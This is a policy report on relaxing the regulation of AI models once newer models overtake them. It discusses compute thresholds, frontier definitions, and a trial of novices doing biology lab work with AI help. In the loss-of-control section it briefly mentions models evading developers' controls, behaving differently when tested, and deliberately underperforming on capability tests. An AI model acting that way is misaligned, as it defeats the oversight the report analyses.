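# Relaxing the regulation of AI models as they fall behind the frontier

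## What it means for a model to fall behind the frontier

Several governments require companies that develop the most capable AI models to tell a regulator that such a model exists, test it for dangerous abilities, and guard it against theft and misuse. These duties take effect when a model is new and nobody understands it very well. Within months, the same company or a rival releases a better model, but the earlier one often remains available for years. This raises the question of whether the regulator should then relax the earlier model's regulation, which means removing or lightening duties that applied when it was new.

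Much of the disagreement about relaxing regulation arises because people use "behind" for at least three different conditions. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what a model is and how its developer lets other people use it.

### Models, weights and training compute

A model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters, plus some code to run it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes training as a repeated process in which the developer exposes the model to a great deal of data and the parameters adapt in response. Most people in the field call the parameters of a trained model its weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers to run them can use the model without anything more from the developer.

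This report is about general-purpose models, so the same weights can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, say that such models usually reach the public through chatbots, APIs (interfaces through which other companies' software sends requests to the model) or open release. With a chatbot or an API, the model usually stays on servers that the provider controls. The provider of a hosted model like this can monitor its use, change it or withdraw it. Anybody can download the weights of an open-weight model. Its developer can publish a better version or ask people to stop using the old one, but can't recall copies already downloaded.

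Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI training chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 operations would take roughly a thousand A100s a year.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law applies extra duties to a model or its developer. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter because developers can calculate training compute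 before anyone uses the model, outsiders can check the figure, and more compute has tended to bring more capability. But they also call compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and would use finer measures, such as tests of what the model can do, to decide which safeguards it needs.

### Three meanings of "behind"

A model can be behind the frontier in the sense that it was released long ago, that the best models are more capable, or that it falls below a legal threshold. The first two can occur separately, but they often go together, which is probably why people treat them as one.

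The scores and compute estimates for the real models below come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into a single scale of general capability, on which a model scores higher by doing better on harder tests. The units are arbitrary. According to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5.

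| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP, estimated) | Index score | Points below the best score in June 2026 | Position relative to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (hosted) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 125.8 | 35.5 | above |
| gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | 5 August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.6 | 20.7 | below |
| GPT-5 (hosted) | 7 August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 | 11.3 | above |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open-weight) | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 149.7 | 11.6 | below |

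A model can be well behind the frontier on the day it is released. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a fairly small model released two days before GPT-5, scored more than nine points below GPT-5 and also below the company's o1, which was already eight months old.

GPT-4 is the opposite case. It's old by this field's standards, and the best model of June 2026 scored 35 points higher. But the amount of compute used to train it won't change, so GPT-4 will stay above the 10^25 threshold unless a legislature raises that threshold. Meanwhile, gpt-oss-120b stays below it, though it took less than a quarter of the compute and does much better on the tests. A rule based on compute alone would therefore treat the weaker model more strictly.

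The DeepSeek model, from a Chinese developer, is awkward for another reason: it roughly matched GPT-5 with training compute that Epoch estimates at about three per cent below the 10^25 threshold. That margin is too small to rely on, because the estimate could easily be off by more and because people disagree about what to count. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. Under a recital of the EU Act, the total would also include everything the developer does before release to make the model more capable. In 2024, Heim and Koessler wrote that this later work usually took about one per cent as much compute as the main run, though they knew of a case at about 14 per cent. Adding 14 per cent would put DeepSeek-V4-Pro over the threshold, while adding one per cent would not.

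The line can move too. Heim and Koessler give reasons for shifting it in either direction. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, which argues for lowering it. Regulators may learn that the models just above it pose little danger, or society may get better at coping with attacks and failures, and those are arguments for raising it. If a regulator does raise it, some models will drop below the threshold overnight although neither they nor their competitors have changed at all. (GPT-4 would have fallen outside the American line of 10^26 from the start.)

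The second meaning matters most for relaxing regulation. The frontier is the highest level of general capability that any AI model has reached at a given date. In this report, an "older" model is one that was at or near the frontier when its developer released it and that better models have since clearly overtaken. GPT-4 is an older model in this sense, but gpt-oss-120b is not, regardless of its age, because it was never near the frontier.

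This is a relative definition, and not everyone who writes about frontier models uses one. Anderljung and colleagues define them in absolute terms, as highly capable general models that could have dangerous capabilities "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". A model that meets this definition still meets it after better models come out, because the definition doesn't depend on what other models can do. Yet they suggest that, in practice, a regulator might find these models by looking for ones that advance the state of the art. The two approaches picked out much the same models in 2023, but they pick out different ones as models age. Someone who starts from the absolute definition will find it much harder to see why being overtaken should matter.

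A general score also averages over subjects. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering because a model's standing can differ between fields. A model that is 20 points behind overall could be closer to the frontier, or further from it, at a specific task such as finding security holes.

### How quickly models lose the lead

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. The next-longest lead, o1's, lasted 98 days. Including Claude 3 Opus passing GPT-4, the leader changed 17 times up to June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Epoch also estimates that growth in the best score sped up by about 90 per cent around April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

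The seven-week figure is striking, but I would be careful about resting policy on it.

 

Epoch counts any increase in the top score as a change at the top, and it recalculates past scores as new tests come in. GPT-5 lost first place after 61 days to GPT-5 Pro, from the same company, by half a point. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 missed the top by 0.3 points, on a scale where the uncertainty around each leading model spans more than ten points. In Epoch's table, the first models whose whole range of plausible scores lay above GPT-5's were GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, more than eight months after GPT-5's release. This is a strict test, and a regulator might accept a weaker one. GPT-5 was therefore overtaken after either two months or more than eight, depending on whether "overtaken" means "no longer first" or "clearly worse".

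More recent rankings from a different index show a similar pattern. OpenAI released its flagship GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 then led the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index with 65 points, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60. (These points aren't comparable with Epoch's.) Less than three months after its release, the September model scored about 57, level with GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's mid-priced everyday model, which cost $1.01 per task against $6.24 for Astra.

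Even the ranking of the top models depends on who is measuring. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, although Fable was ahead on the Artificial Analysis index. A developer could probably find a benchmark to support whichever claim it preferred, that its model had been overtaken or that it had not.

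### The duties at stake

The details differ from one law to the next, but the special duties on highly capable models mostly come from a short list:

- Notification: the developer tells a regulator that it is training, or has trained, a model above the threshold.
- Capability evaluation: the developer or an outside expert tests whether the model can do particular dangerous things. Anderljung and colleagues give examples such as helping a non-expert to make a biological weapon, or carrying out destructive cyberattacks. They would have the developer repeat its risk assessment if significant new information turns up after release.
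- Safeguards: the developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters what goes in and out, watches for abuse, or limits who gets access.
- Security of weights: the developer protects the file itself against thieves, since a stolen hosted model is in effect an open-weight one.
- Incident reporting: the developer informs the regulator when the model has caused or contributed to serious harm.
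- Record keeping: the developer preserves test results, technical documentation and decisions, so that somebody can check later what it knew and when.

By the time a model falls behind the frontier, its developer has already sent the notification and run the first round of tests, which took place before release. Relaxing those duties for an older model therefore saves nothing. A regulator can only lighten the duties that continue: repeat evaluations, maintenance of safeguards, security, reporting and record-keeping.

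Developers of open-weight models can do even less. Guarding the weights is pointless when anyone can download them, and whoever does can remove the safeguards. Developers can still retest the model, pass on reports of harm and keep their records.

### Degrees of relaxation

Some forms of relaxation are very mild. For example, if the developer of a hosted model reports to the regulator every three months and repeats its capability tests twice a year, the regulator could accept one report a year instead, or drop the repeat tests and rely on the results from release. It could also leave every duty in force but give the model lower enforcement priority, so that inspectors spend their time on newer models. That last option leaves the developer's legal exposure unchanged, so a cautious developer gains little from it, and less than a careless one does.

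An exemption goes further by ending a particular duty, such as running a misuse filter, while leaving the others in place. Full removal from scope goes furthest. The model leaves the regulated category and all the special duties end, including those through which the regulator would have learned it had made a mistake. If a regulator waives only the repeat tests, it still receives incident reports, but after full removal those reports may stop.

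This affects restoration, which means reinstating a relaxed duty when new evidence calls for it. Going back from yearly to quarterly reports might take only a letter, but bringing a model back into scope might take a new legal decision. For an open-weight model, that decision would not affect the copies already in circulation.

Heim and Koessler accept that a law may require precautionary safeguards based on compute alone, as long as the regulator can lift them later if they turn out to be unnecessary. But safeguards being unnecessary isn't the same as the model having been overtaken. Supporters and opponents of relaxation disagree mainly about whether being overtaken is good evidence that a model's safeguards are unnecessary.

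General law would still apply to older models if these duties were relaxed. A bank that discriminates against borrowers on the advice of a 2023 model is as liable as one that uses a model released last week. Using GPT-4 to write fraudulent emails is still fraud, and a company that builds an old model into a toy still has to sell a safe toy. Heim and Koessler think that most requirements on AI shouldn't depend on training compute, and Anderljung and colleagues present frontier regulation as one part of a much wider set of policies. Relaxation would reduce only the additional duties on frontier models, many of which are meant to prevent harm too large for a lawsuit to remedy afterwards.

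## The argument for relaxing, and the rules it applies to

The case for relaxing regulation comes largely from people who wanted strict rules for new models. Anderljung and colleagues proposed registration, outside scrutiny and perhaps licences for companies at the frontier. But in an appendix on legal definitions, they call frontier AI "a dynamic category". They write that a model may stop qualifying because society has better defences against advanced AI or because people understand the risks better.

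Anderljung and colleagues define frontier models by the danger they could pose, which depends partly on the world around them. If a model can break into hospital computers through a particular kind of flaw, it becomes less dangerous when hospitals fix that flaw. Under this definition, GPT-4 could have stopped being a frontier model before anyone released a better one.

Some of the paper's authors preferred to define the frontier by novelty. A regulator might then look for models that use more training compute than any system already deployed. Under such a rule, a model would no longer count as frontier once one trained with more compute was in use.

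Later relative definitions add a delay. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, quotes that definition and adopts a similar one, which covers models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. Under either definition, a model stops counting as frontier about a year after a better one arrives. On Epoch AI's index, Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 at the end of February 2024, so GPT-4 would have stopped counting as frontier around the start of March 2025, almost two years after its release. The Forum's definition also allows models to be compared on tests of high-risk capabilities, so a model could fall behind in general and still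 count as frontier because it is unusually good at virology, for example.

People whose main worry is overregulation have also taken up the idea. *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, argues a version of it and warns that too broad a definition would put unnecessary rules on relatively benign models.

### The premises

The parts of the argument are scattered across these works, but they fit together as follows.

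1. Strict duties on a new model are a response to uncertainty about what it can do. (The rules discussed at the end of this section test this.)
2. That uncertainty shrinks with time. (Tested in "Whether risks become better understood as models age".)
3. Better alternatives and better defences reduce what an older model adds to the risk. (Tested in "Whether newer models and better defences make older ones less dangerous" and then, against what people actually do with such models, in "How older models stay in use and cause harm".)
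4. Oversight is scarce and costly. (Tested in "Regulators' workload, compliance costs and the side effects of exemption".)
5. So the duties on a given model should decline.

Anderljung and colleagues give the main reason to think uncertainty justifies strict duties. Specific abilities can improve quite suddenly as models get larger, and nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task someone might use it for. Heim and Koessler say more bluntly that regulators impose requirements on these models because they might be very risky, not because anyone is sure they are.

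The idea that alternatives matter also comes from Anderljung and colleagues, who would count a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk of harm compared with what people could already do without it. A model that explains how to make a weapon adds little if a library book explains it just as well.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that obligations should be proportionate to risk, so that organisations have the resources to comply and can still innovate. It treats thresholds as a way to focus regulators' attention on the smaller set of companies that need it most.

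These premises depend on different things. People's knowledge of a model depends on how long and how carefully they have studied it. The risk it adds depends on the alternatives and defences available, and the cost of oversight depends partly on how many models a regulator has to watch. Only the point about better alternatives directly concerns falling behind the frontier. If AI progress stopped, today's best models would stay at the frontier, but people would keep learning about them, and the argument from uncertainty would still support relaxing the rules on them.

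A model can fall behind the frontier before anyone has had much time to learn what it can do. GPT-5 lost first place on Epoch AI's index after 61 days. The faster the frontier moves, the weaker the evidence that a model is well understood just because newer ones have overtaken it. The argument for relaxing also assumes that further testing will show the model to be safe. Two years of testing could show that it is more dangerous than its developer thought, and then less uncertainty would be a reason for stricter duties.

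Another objection is to making "a given model" the unit of regulation, as the conclusion does. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the model is a poor unit because developers update their models' weights almost weekly and today's frontier is soon out of date. One alternative it discusses is to regulate the firm, including all the models it develops and how it runs its business. The firm's duties would then still cover an overtaken model for as long as the firm stayed in scope.

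That is a sensible result if the purpose is to supervise how a company behaves. It makes less sense if the purpose is to stop people misusing a particular model, since the model is no safer when it belongs to a company that is too small or too far behind to be covered. But frequent updates are a problem for relaxation under either kind of rule. If a provider keeps changing a hosted model, tests of last year's version are weaker evidence about the version people use now.

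### What moves a threshold up or down

Heim and Koessler expect a compute threshold set out of precaution to rise as understanding improves. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a regulator believes that severe danger begins somewhere between 10^25 and 10^27 operations and, to be cautious, sets the threshold at 10^25. If later evidence shows that models up to 10^26 are harmless, the threshold can rise tenfold. If danger turns out to begin just above 10^25, the threshold stays where it is, and it goes down only if danger begins below the original range.

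That calculation leaves out other changes. Better training algorithms are the main reason to lower a threshold, but Heim and Koessler point out that they are also a reason to raise it. If a capable model takes less compute to train, more start-ups and academics can train one, and a lower threshold would put all of them under rules written for the richest companies. Heim and Koessler call this a possible "regulatory dilemma" and don't claim to have solved it.

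Their reasons concern a threshold, which applies to every past and future model, while the last column of the table shows how each change affects a single existing model.

| Change | Effect on the threshold | Effect on the risk from an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Better training algorithms | Down, because the same compute buys more capability; also up, because more small developers come into scope | None directly |
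| Cheaper computing | Up, because more developers can afford to cross the line | None directly |
| Better understanding | Up, if the findings are reassuring | None, though the estimate of it changes |
| Better defences and institutions | Up | Falls |
| More numerous or more able attackers | Down | Rises |

The strongest reason for lowering thresholds mostly doesn't apply to an existing model. If someone discovers a way to train models with a tenth of the compute, GPT-4 doesn't become more capable. Better prompts, tools and further training can make an existing model more capable, but that is a separate problem, and a serious one for the claim that uncertainty shrinks. So one can consistently believe that the threshold for new models should fall and that the duties on a particular old model should be reduced.

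Raising the threshold is therefore a poor way to relax the rules for older models. Any compute threshold high enough to exempt GPT-4 also exempts new models trained with the same compute, and some of those are far better. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro took less than half as much compute as GPT-4, and it scored 24 points higher. A regulator who wants to relax the duties on GPT-4 needs a rule that applies specifically to GPT-4 or to models of similar ability.

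Cost is a different kind of reason from the others. When computing gets cheaper, more developers cross the threshold, but the risk from a model at that threshold stays the same. A regulator can raise the threshold to reduce the burden, but Heim and Koessler say that society then accepts more risk. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher EU threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Easing the burden may be a good reason to raise the threshold, particularly if about 165 models exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, as *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects, but it isn't evidence that any of those models is safe.

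A legislature could also let the threshold move automatically. Heim and Koessler mention tying it to the model trained with the most compute at the time, or setting it at a tenth of that amount. They estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes roughly 20 months. Under the more cautious one-tenth formula, a model that broke the record for training compute would leave the regulated category about 20 months after its release, even if no one had learned anything about it in the meantime. That is a good reason to let regulators override such a formula, as Heim and Koessler would.

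### Above, at or below the frontier

In 2024, Heim and Koessler divided models into three tiers by training compute, to show what a regulator takes on by putting the threshold in one place or another:

- Above the frontier (10^26 to 10^27 operations at the time) were models that, as far as anyone had officially reported, did not exist yet. These are the most important ones to cover, in their view, because they might have dangerous abilities that nobody has seen before. A threshold this high affects few companies but could miss some risky models.
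- At the frontier (10^25 to 10^26) were the best existing models. Some of their developers had reported that they had no dangerous capabilities, and governments might want to check.
- Below the frontier (10^24 to 10^25) were models that people knew better, though not completely. Covering them gives a large margin of safety, at the price of regulating many models that turn out to be harmless.

As the frontier advances, an older model drops from the middle tier to the bottom one, and a fixed threshold also falls relative to the frontier. The threshold of 10^25 operations marked the bottom of the frontier tier in July 2024. If training compute at the frontier grew fourfold a year, the same threshold would have marked the bottom of the tier below by about March 2026. The EU would then have adopted, without choosing to, what Heim and Koessler call a very cautious approach.

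Actual training compute has grown less regularly than that. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 is only about three times its estimate for GPT-4. Still, the complaint is fairly common. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April 2026 that experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to doing so.

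However, Heim and Koessler warn that the lowest tier, a threshold below the frontier, could be warranted if society fails to keep pace with increasingly capable models. This is a problem for the first premise, because people understand models below the frontier comparatively well. A regulator who keeps strict duties on them because society hasn't kept pace isn't mainly responding to uncertainty. The regulator may understand the danger well and keep the duties because nobody has dealt with it.

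### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two kinds of policy aim. The distinction helps separate the rules that are affected when a model falls behind the frontier from those that aren't. A frontier target concerns whichever models are most advanced at the time. Her example is wanting to know how quickly the world is approaching artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work). A fixed-capability target concerns every model that can do a particular dangerous thing, such as help a novice hack the US power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage.

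The distinction matters because training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, while reproducing any given level of ability gets cheaper. Toner says that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government pursuing a frontier target has a handful of large companies to deal with, while one pursuing a fixed-capability target has more models and more people to worry about every year.

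The two aims are easy to confuse before any model has the dangerous ability. If no model can yet help a novice make a biological weapon, the first one that can will probably be among the best, so watching the frontier is a reasonable way to pursue the fixed-capability target too. After a leading model gains that ability, others follow, and the first model keeps the ability when they overtake it. From then on, rules that cover only the frontier leave out some of the dangerous models.

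### Reporting the largest training runs

The reporting rule in the revoked US executive order targeted frontier models. It required companies to tell the government about their largest models while these were still being planned or trained, describe how they protected the weights, and share the results of safety tests. Heim and Koessler say such reporting is valuable because it gives early notice of problems and a sense of what is coming next.

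Once a model has been overtaken, that reason no longer applies. The government would learn almost nothing about the next model from a yearly filing about a three-year-old one. To measure the speed of progress, officials also need figures for older models, but they can keep the figures they already have.

Developers of older models have already reported them, so relaxing this rule would only benefit developers of new models no larger than the leading models of a few years ago. If the government only wants to watch the frontier, it has no reason to ask these developers for reports, and it can raise the reporting threshold as the frontier moves.

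### Preventing help with a biological weapon

Suppose a hosted model released in 2025 could give a novice enough help to produce a known pathogen, so its provider filters out requests for that help. In 2026 several better models come out, but the 2025 model is as capable as before. If the provider removes the filter because the model is no longer at the frontier, a novice can get the help that the filter blocked.

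The example is plausible. Toner cites OpenAI's safety documentation for Deep Research, a research tool, in which the company warned that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. She concluded that it was already time to start preparing. OpenAI's release of newer models did not reduce what those older models could do.

Other developments could make the filter unnecessary. Careful tests might show that the instructions the model gives don't work. Companies that make DNA to order might screen their customers so well that a novice couldn't get the materials. Or the same help might be available from an open-weight model, in which case removing the filter would add little danger. Each of these could happen while the model was still the most capable, and a model could fall years behind without any of them happening.

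Some people reply that the frontier is what matters even here, because defenders can use the newest models against anything an attacker does with an older one. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases. But a better model only helps if somebody uses it to repair the software or develop the vaccine, and if hospitals and power companies then install the repair and people take the vaccine. A regulator can check whether that has happened, but not from a benchmark ranking.

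Toner thinks that restricting access to a fixed capability gets more invasive and less effective over time, so she does not defend permanent restrictions. She compares it to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until anyone with a large plot of land was a suspect. She advises using the time before a capability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to build up defences.

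So a regulator can justify relaxing a rule of this kind either because the danger has passed or because the rule no longer does much about it, and it should know which reason it is relying on. If good defences have made the filter unnecessary, the regulator can drop it and turn to something else. But if the filter has become pointless because anyone can download an equivalent model, the danger is still there and people need some other protection from it.

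Some duties serve both kinds of aim. Strong security around a new model's weights keeps a rival government from acquiring a leading model and criminals from acquiring a dangerous one. Once better models overtake it, the rival has less to gain from stealing it, but criminals may have as much to gain as before.

### Guarding against loss of control

Lawmakers often combine these aims. In October 2026, the broadcaster CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* described a draft bill that would let the US government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than a billion dollars in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls.

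Under Toner's classification, weapons and cyberattacks call for fixed-capability targets. The bill's harm test is also absolute, so an old model could meet it as easily as a new one. But the independent evaluators would periodically assess each lab and its frontier models, so whether anyone still assessed an old model could depend on how "frontier" is defined.

The risk that a model evades its developer's controls is harder to classify, and Toner deliberately leaves it out of her argument. She writes that people have a lot of experience with criminals using new tools but none with machines smarter and more capable than themselves, and she is much less confident that society could adapt to such machines.

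There is a good case for aiming rules on loss of control at frontier models. The model most likely to outwit the people in charge of it is presumably one of the most capable, and it might do so inside the company before its release. According to CNA, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that AI agents acting together might seize the whole internet in a year or less. Stricter duties on a chatbot from 2023 would do very little to reduce that risk.

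On the other hand, breaking out of a particular company's computers takes a certain amount of skill. A model skilled enough to do it will still be able to after better models appear, unless the company improves its security. That makes loss of control look like a fixed-capability problem, just as hacking is when a human criminal directs it.

Neither classification quite fits, because what matters most is how the model compares with whatever is supervising it. A developer can use its newest model to monitor an older one, and to find and close the security holes that the older one might have exploited. An older hosted model can therefore become easier to control as the frontier advances. Newer models do not help in this way if the company leaves the old model running on old systems because its best engineers have moved to other work, or if somebody downloads an open-weight model, gives it access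 to a bank account and an email address, and never checks what it does.

A long record without trouble is also harder to interpret here than it is for misuse. Anderljung and colleagues point out that models sometimes behave differently in testing than in deployment, which is especially worrying if the dangerous behaviour first appears in deployment. Heim and Koessler mention that a deceptive model might deliberately do badly on tests of its abilities. Three years without trouble are still some evidence that a model is safe, and better evidence if it had many chances to cause trouble under close supervision. But they don't show what it would do with new tools and less supervision, and a regulator who relaxed the monitoring duties would be allowing less supervision.

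## Whether risks become better understood as models age

The argument for relaxing regulation depends on people knowing more about a model two years after its release than on the first day. In many ways they do. Users have tried things its developer never thought of, outside researchers have published their own tests, and companies that built products on it have learned where it fails. Journalists and courts have documented some of its failures.

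A model also usually stays the same while people study it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes the current generation of language models as largely static. A model could in principle keep learning after release, but learning new tasks tends to make it worse at old ones, so developers mostly leave the weights alone between versions. A test from last year was therefore run on the same weights that people use today, unless somebody has changed them. Researchers can check this directly if they have a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, but for a hosted model they have to take the provider's word for it.

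But everyday use mostly reveals common failures. If a model invents legal citations, thousands of people will run into the problem and some will complain. Very few people ask a model for help with a pathogen, and those who do rarely publish the results.

Safeguards make this evidence weaker still. If a provider has filtered out dangerous virology questions for two years and nothing has gone wrong, the regulator has evidence that the model is safe with the filter on, but can learn very little from that record about what would happen if the provider removed it. Before allowing that, the regulator needs somebody to test the model without the filter, and good tests of that kind are slow and expensive.

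### A trial with novices in a laboratory

The best public example is a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which calls it the largest and longest of its kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to work with the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to work with the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers, so the trial measured what the models could do rather than how well the classifiers worked.

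For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance in a laboratory. Their tasks together modelled building a virus from a known genetic sequence, though the virus was an adeno-associated virus, which isn't known to cause disease. The main measure was how many people completed the three core steps of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

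AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also broke the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed each of 21 of those steps. Even so, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

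Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all the tasks after the fact. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from AI making success a quarter less likely to making it more than two and a half times as likely.

This result is reassuring about mid-2025 models in one important respect, because it is hard to reconcile with the idea that one of them could turn a typical novice into a competent virologist in two months. In this case more study reduced the uncertainty, and it corrected what well-informed people believed. In a companion survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12 per cent of novices would complete the core steps without AI and 27 per cent with it. A regulator who had relied on those forecasts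 would have overestimated both how well novices would do on their own and how much AI would help them.

However, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core steps, a trial with so few successes would have detected the effect only about 36 per cent of the time. With two more successes, the AI group would have come out ahead. A doubling could also matter a great deal if many people tried, even though each would still probably fail.

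Other users might also get more from the same models. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of those in the AI group never uploaded an image for it to analyse. Someone with a biology degree might notice wrong answers that a novice would miss. But a real attempt would have been harder in some ways, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or join the steps into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, or as an estimate of what the models could do with better software around them.

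The trial ended on 22 August 2025, but the paper is dated 18 February 2026. By October, GPT-5 had already lost first place on Epoch AI's index. If a law had relaxed the rules for GPT-5 as soon as another model overtook it, the regulator would have acted four months before these results appeared. The regulator could also have learned little about GPT-5 in particular from the results, because participants could choose from many models and had GPT-5 only from 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended.

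### How a model can improve after release

The main objection to the premise is that studying a model tells people what it can do with today's methods, and the methods improve. Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that don't come from a better base model. They describe three sources:

- Inference gain comes from more computation at use. The model can work on a problem for longer, or attempt it many times.
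- Systems gain comes from what people build around the model, such as better prompts, a web browser, or software that lets several copies of the model work together. Goemans and colleagues also include extra training for a narrow purpose.
- Asset gain comes from special data, equipment or expertise that the developer didn't have. A government might connect a model to its own collection of undisclosed software flaws.

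One of their examples is Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that gave a language model tools such as a code browser and a debugger. They describe it as the first language-model agent to find a zero-day, a security flaw unknown to the software's makers.

Their example of inference gain is more striking. A new way of using extra computation let Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open-weight model with four billion parameters, perform about as well as o3-mini (high), a larger reasoning model from OpenAI on its highest setting. *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The model first writes 16 separate solutions to a problem. The software then gives it random groups of four and prompts it to write a better solution from each group, until there are 16 new ones. This repeats for several rounds, and the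 software picks one of the final solutions at random. The model gets no information about which solutions are right, and its weights don't change.

| Test | Normal use (%) | With the new method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME-25 (competition mathematics) | 43.9 | 73.2 |
| HMMT-25 (competition mathematics) | 27.2 | 47.6 |
| LiveCodeBench-v6 (programming) | 49.6 | 56.7 |
| Reasoning Gym (games) | 53.9 | 69.0 |
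| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 41.9 | 47.4 |

The gains are large in mathematics and small on the knowledge test. That makes sense, because comparing several attempts can reveal a mistake in algebra but can't supply a fact the model never learned. Among dangerous uses, extra computation might likewise help more with finding security holes, where the model can reason from the code it is given, than with tasks that require obscure laboratory knowledge.

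This offers little reassurance in biology, though. In the laboratory trial, people using AI struggled particularly with assembling DNA, because the models often gave them the wrong sequences and reagents. Hong and colleagues note that newer tools built for biology make far fewer such errors. Better software might therefore remove part of what held the novices back in 2025.

Qwen3-4B was small when it was new and never came near the frontier, so it isn't an older model in this report's sense. The Qwen example shows that a fixed model file can do much more with a new method, but it doesn't show how much a former frontier model gains after years on the market.

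### Measurements on models that were already out

People have known about such improvements for a while. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed the techniques available at the time and expressed their effects as "compute-equivalent gains". A technique has a gain of five if it improves a model as much as training it with five times the compute would. Most of the techniques had a gain above five, and some were above 20. When a technique required extra training, this typically used less than one per cent as much compute as the original training.

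One of their cases does concern a model that had already fallen behind. Researchers gave GPT-3.5 software that let it plan, try out and revise its code, and it then scored higher on a programming test than GPT-4 did with basic prompting. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took about ten times as much compute to train. Running GPT-3.5 this way took about 80 times its normal computation, which is expensive for a company with millions of customers but perhaps not for one determined person.

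These figures are rough, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and calculated each gain on particular tests. A technique that matches a twentyfold increase in training compute on mathematics may give no gain on chemistry.

More recent work shows that newer models can also help improve existing ones. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) examines s1, a model that reasons at length. Researchers made s1 by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary open-weight model, on long worked solutions from a reasoning model.

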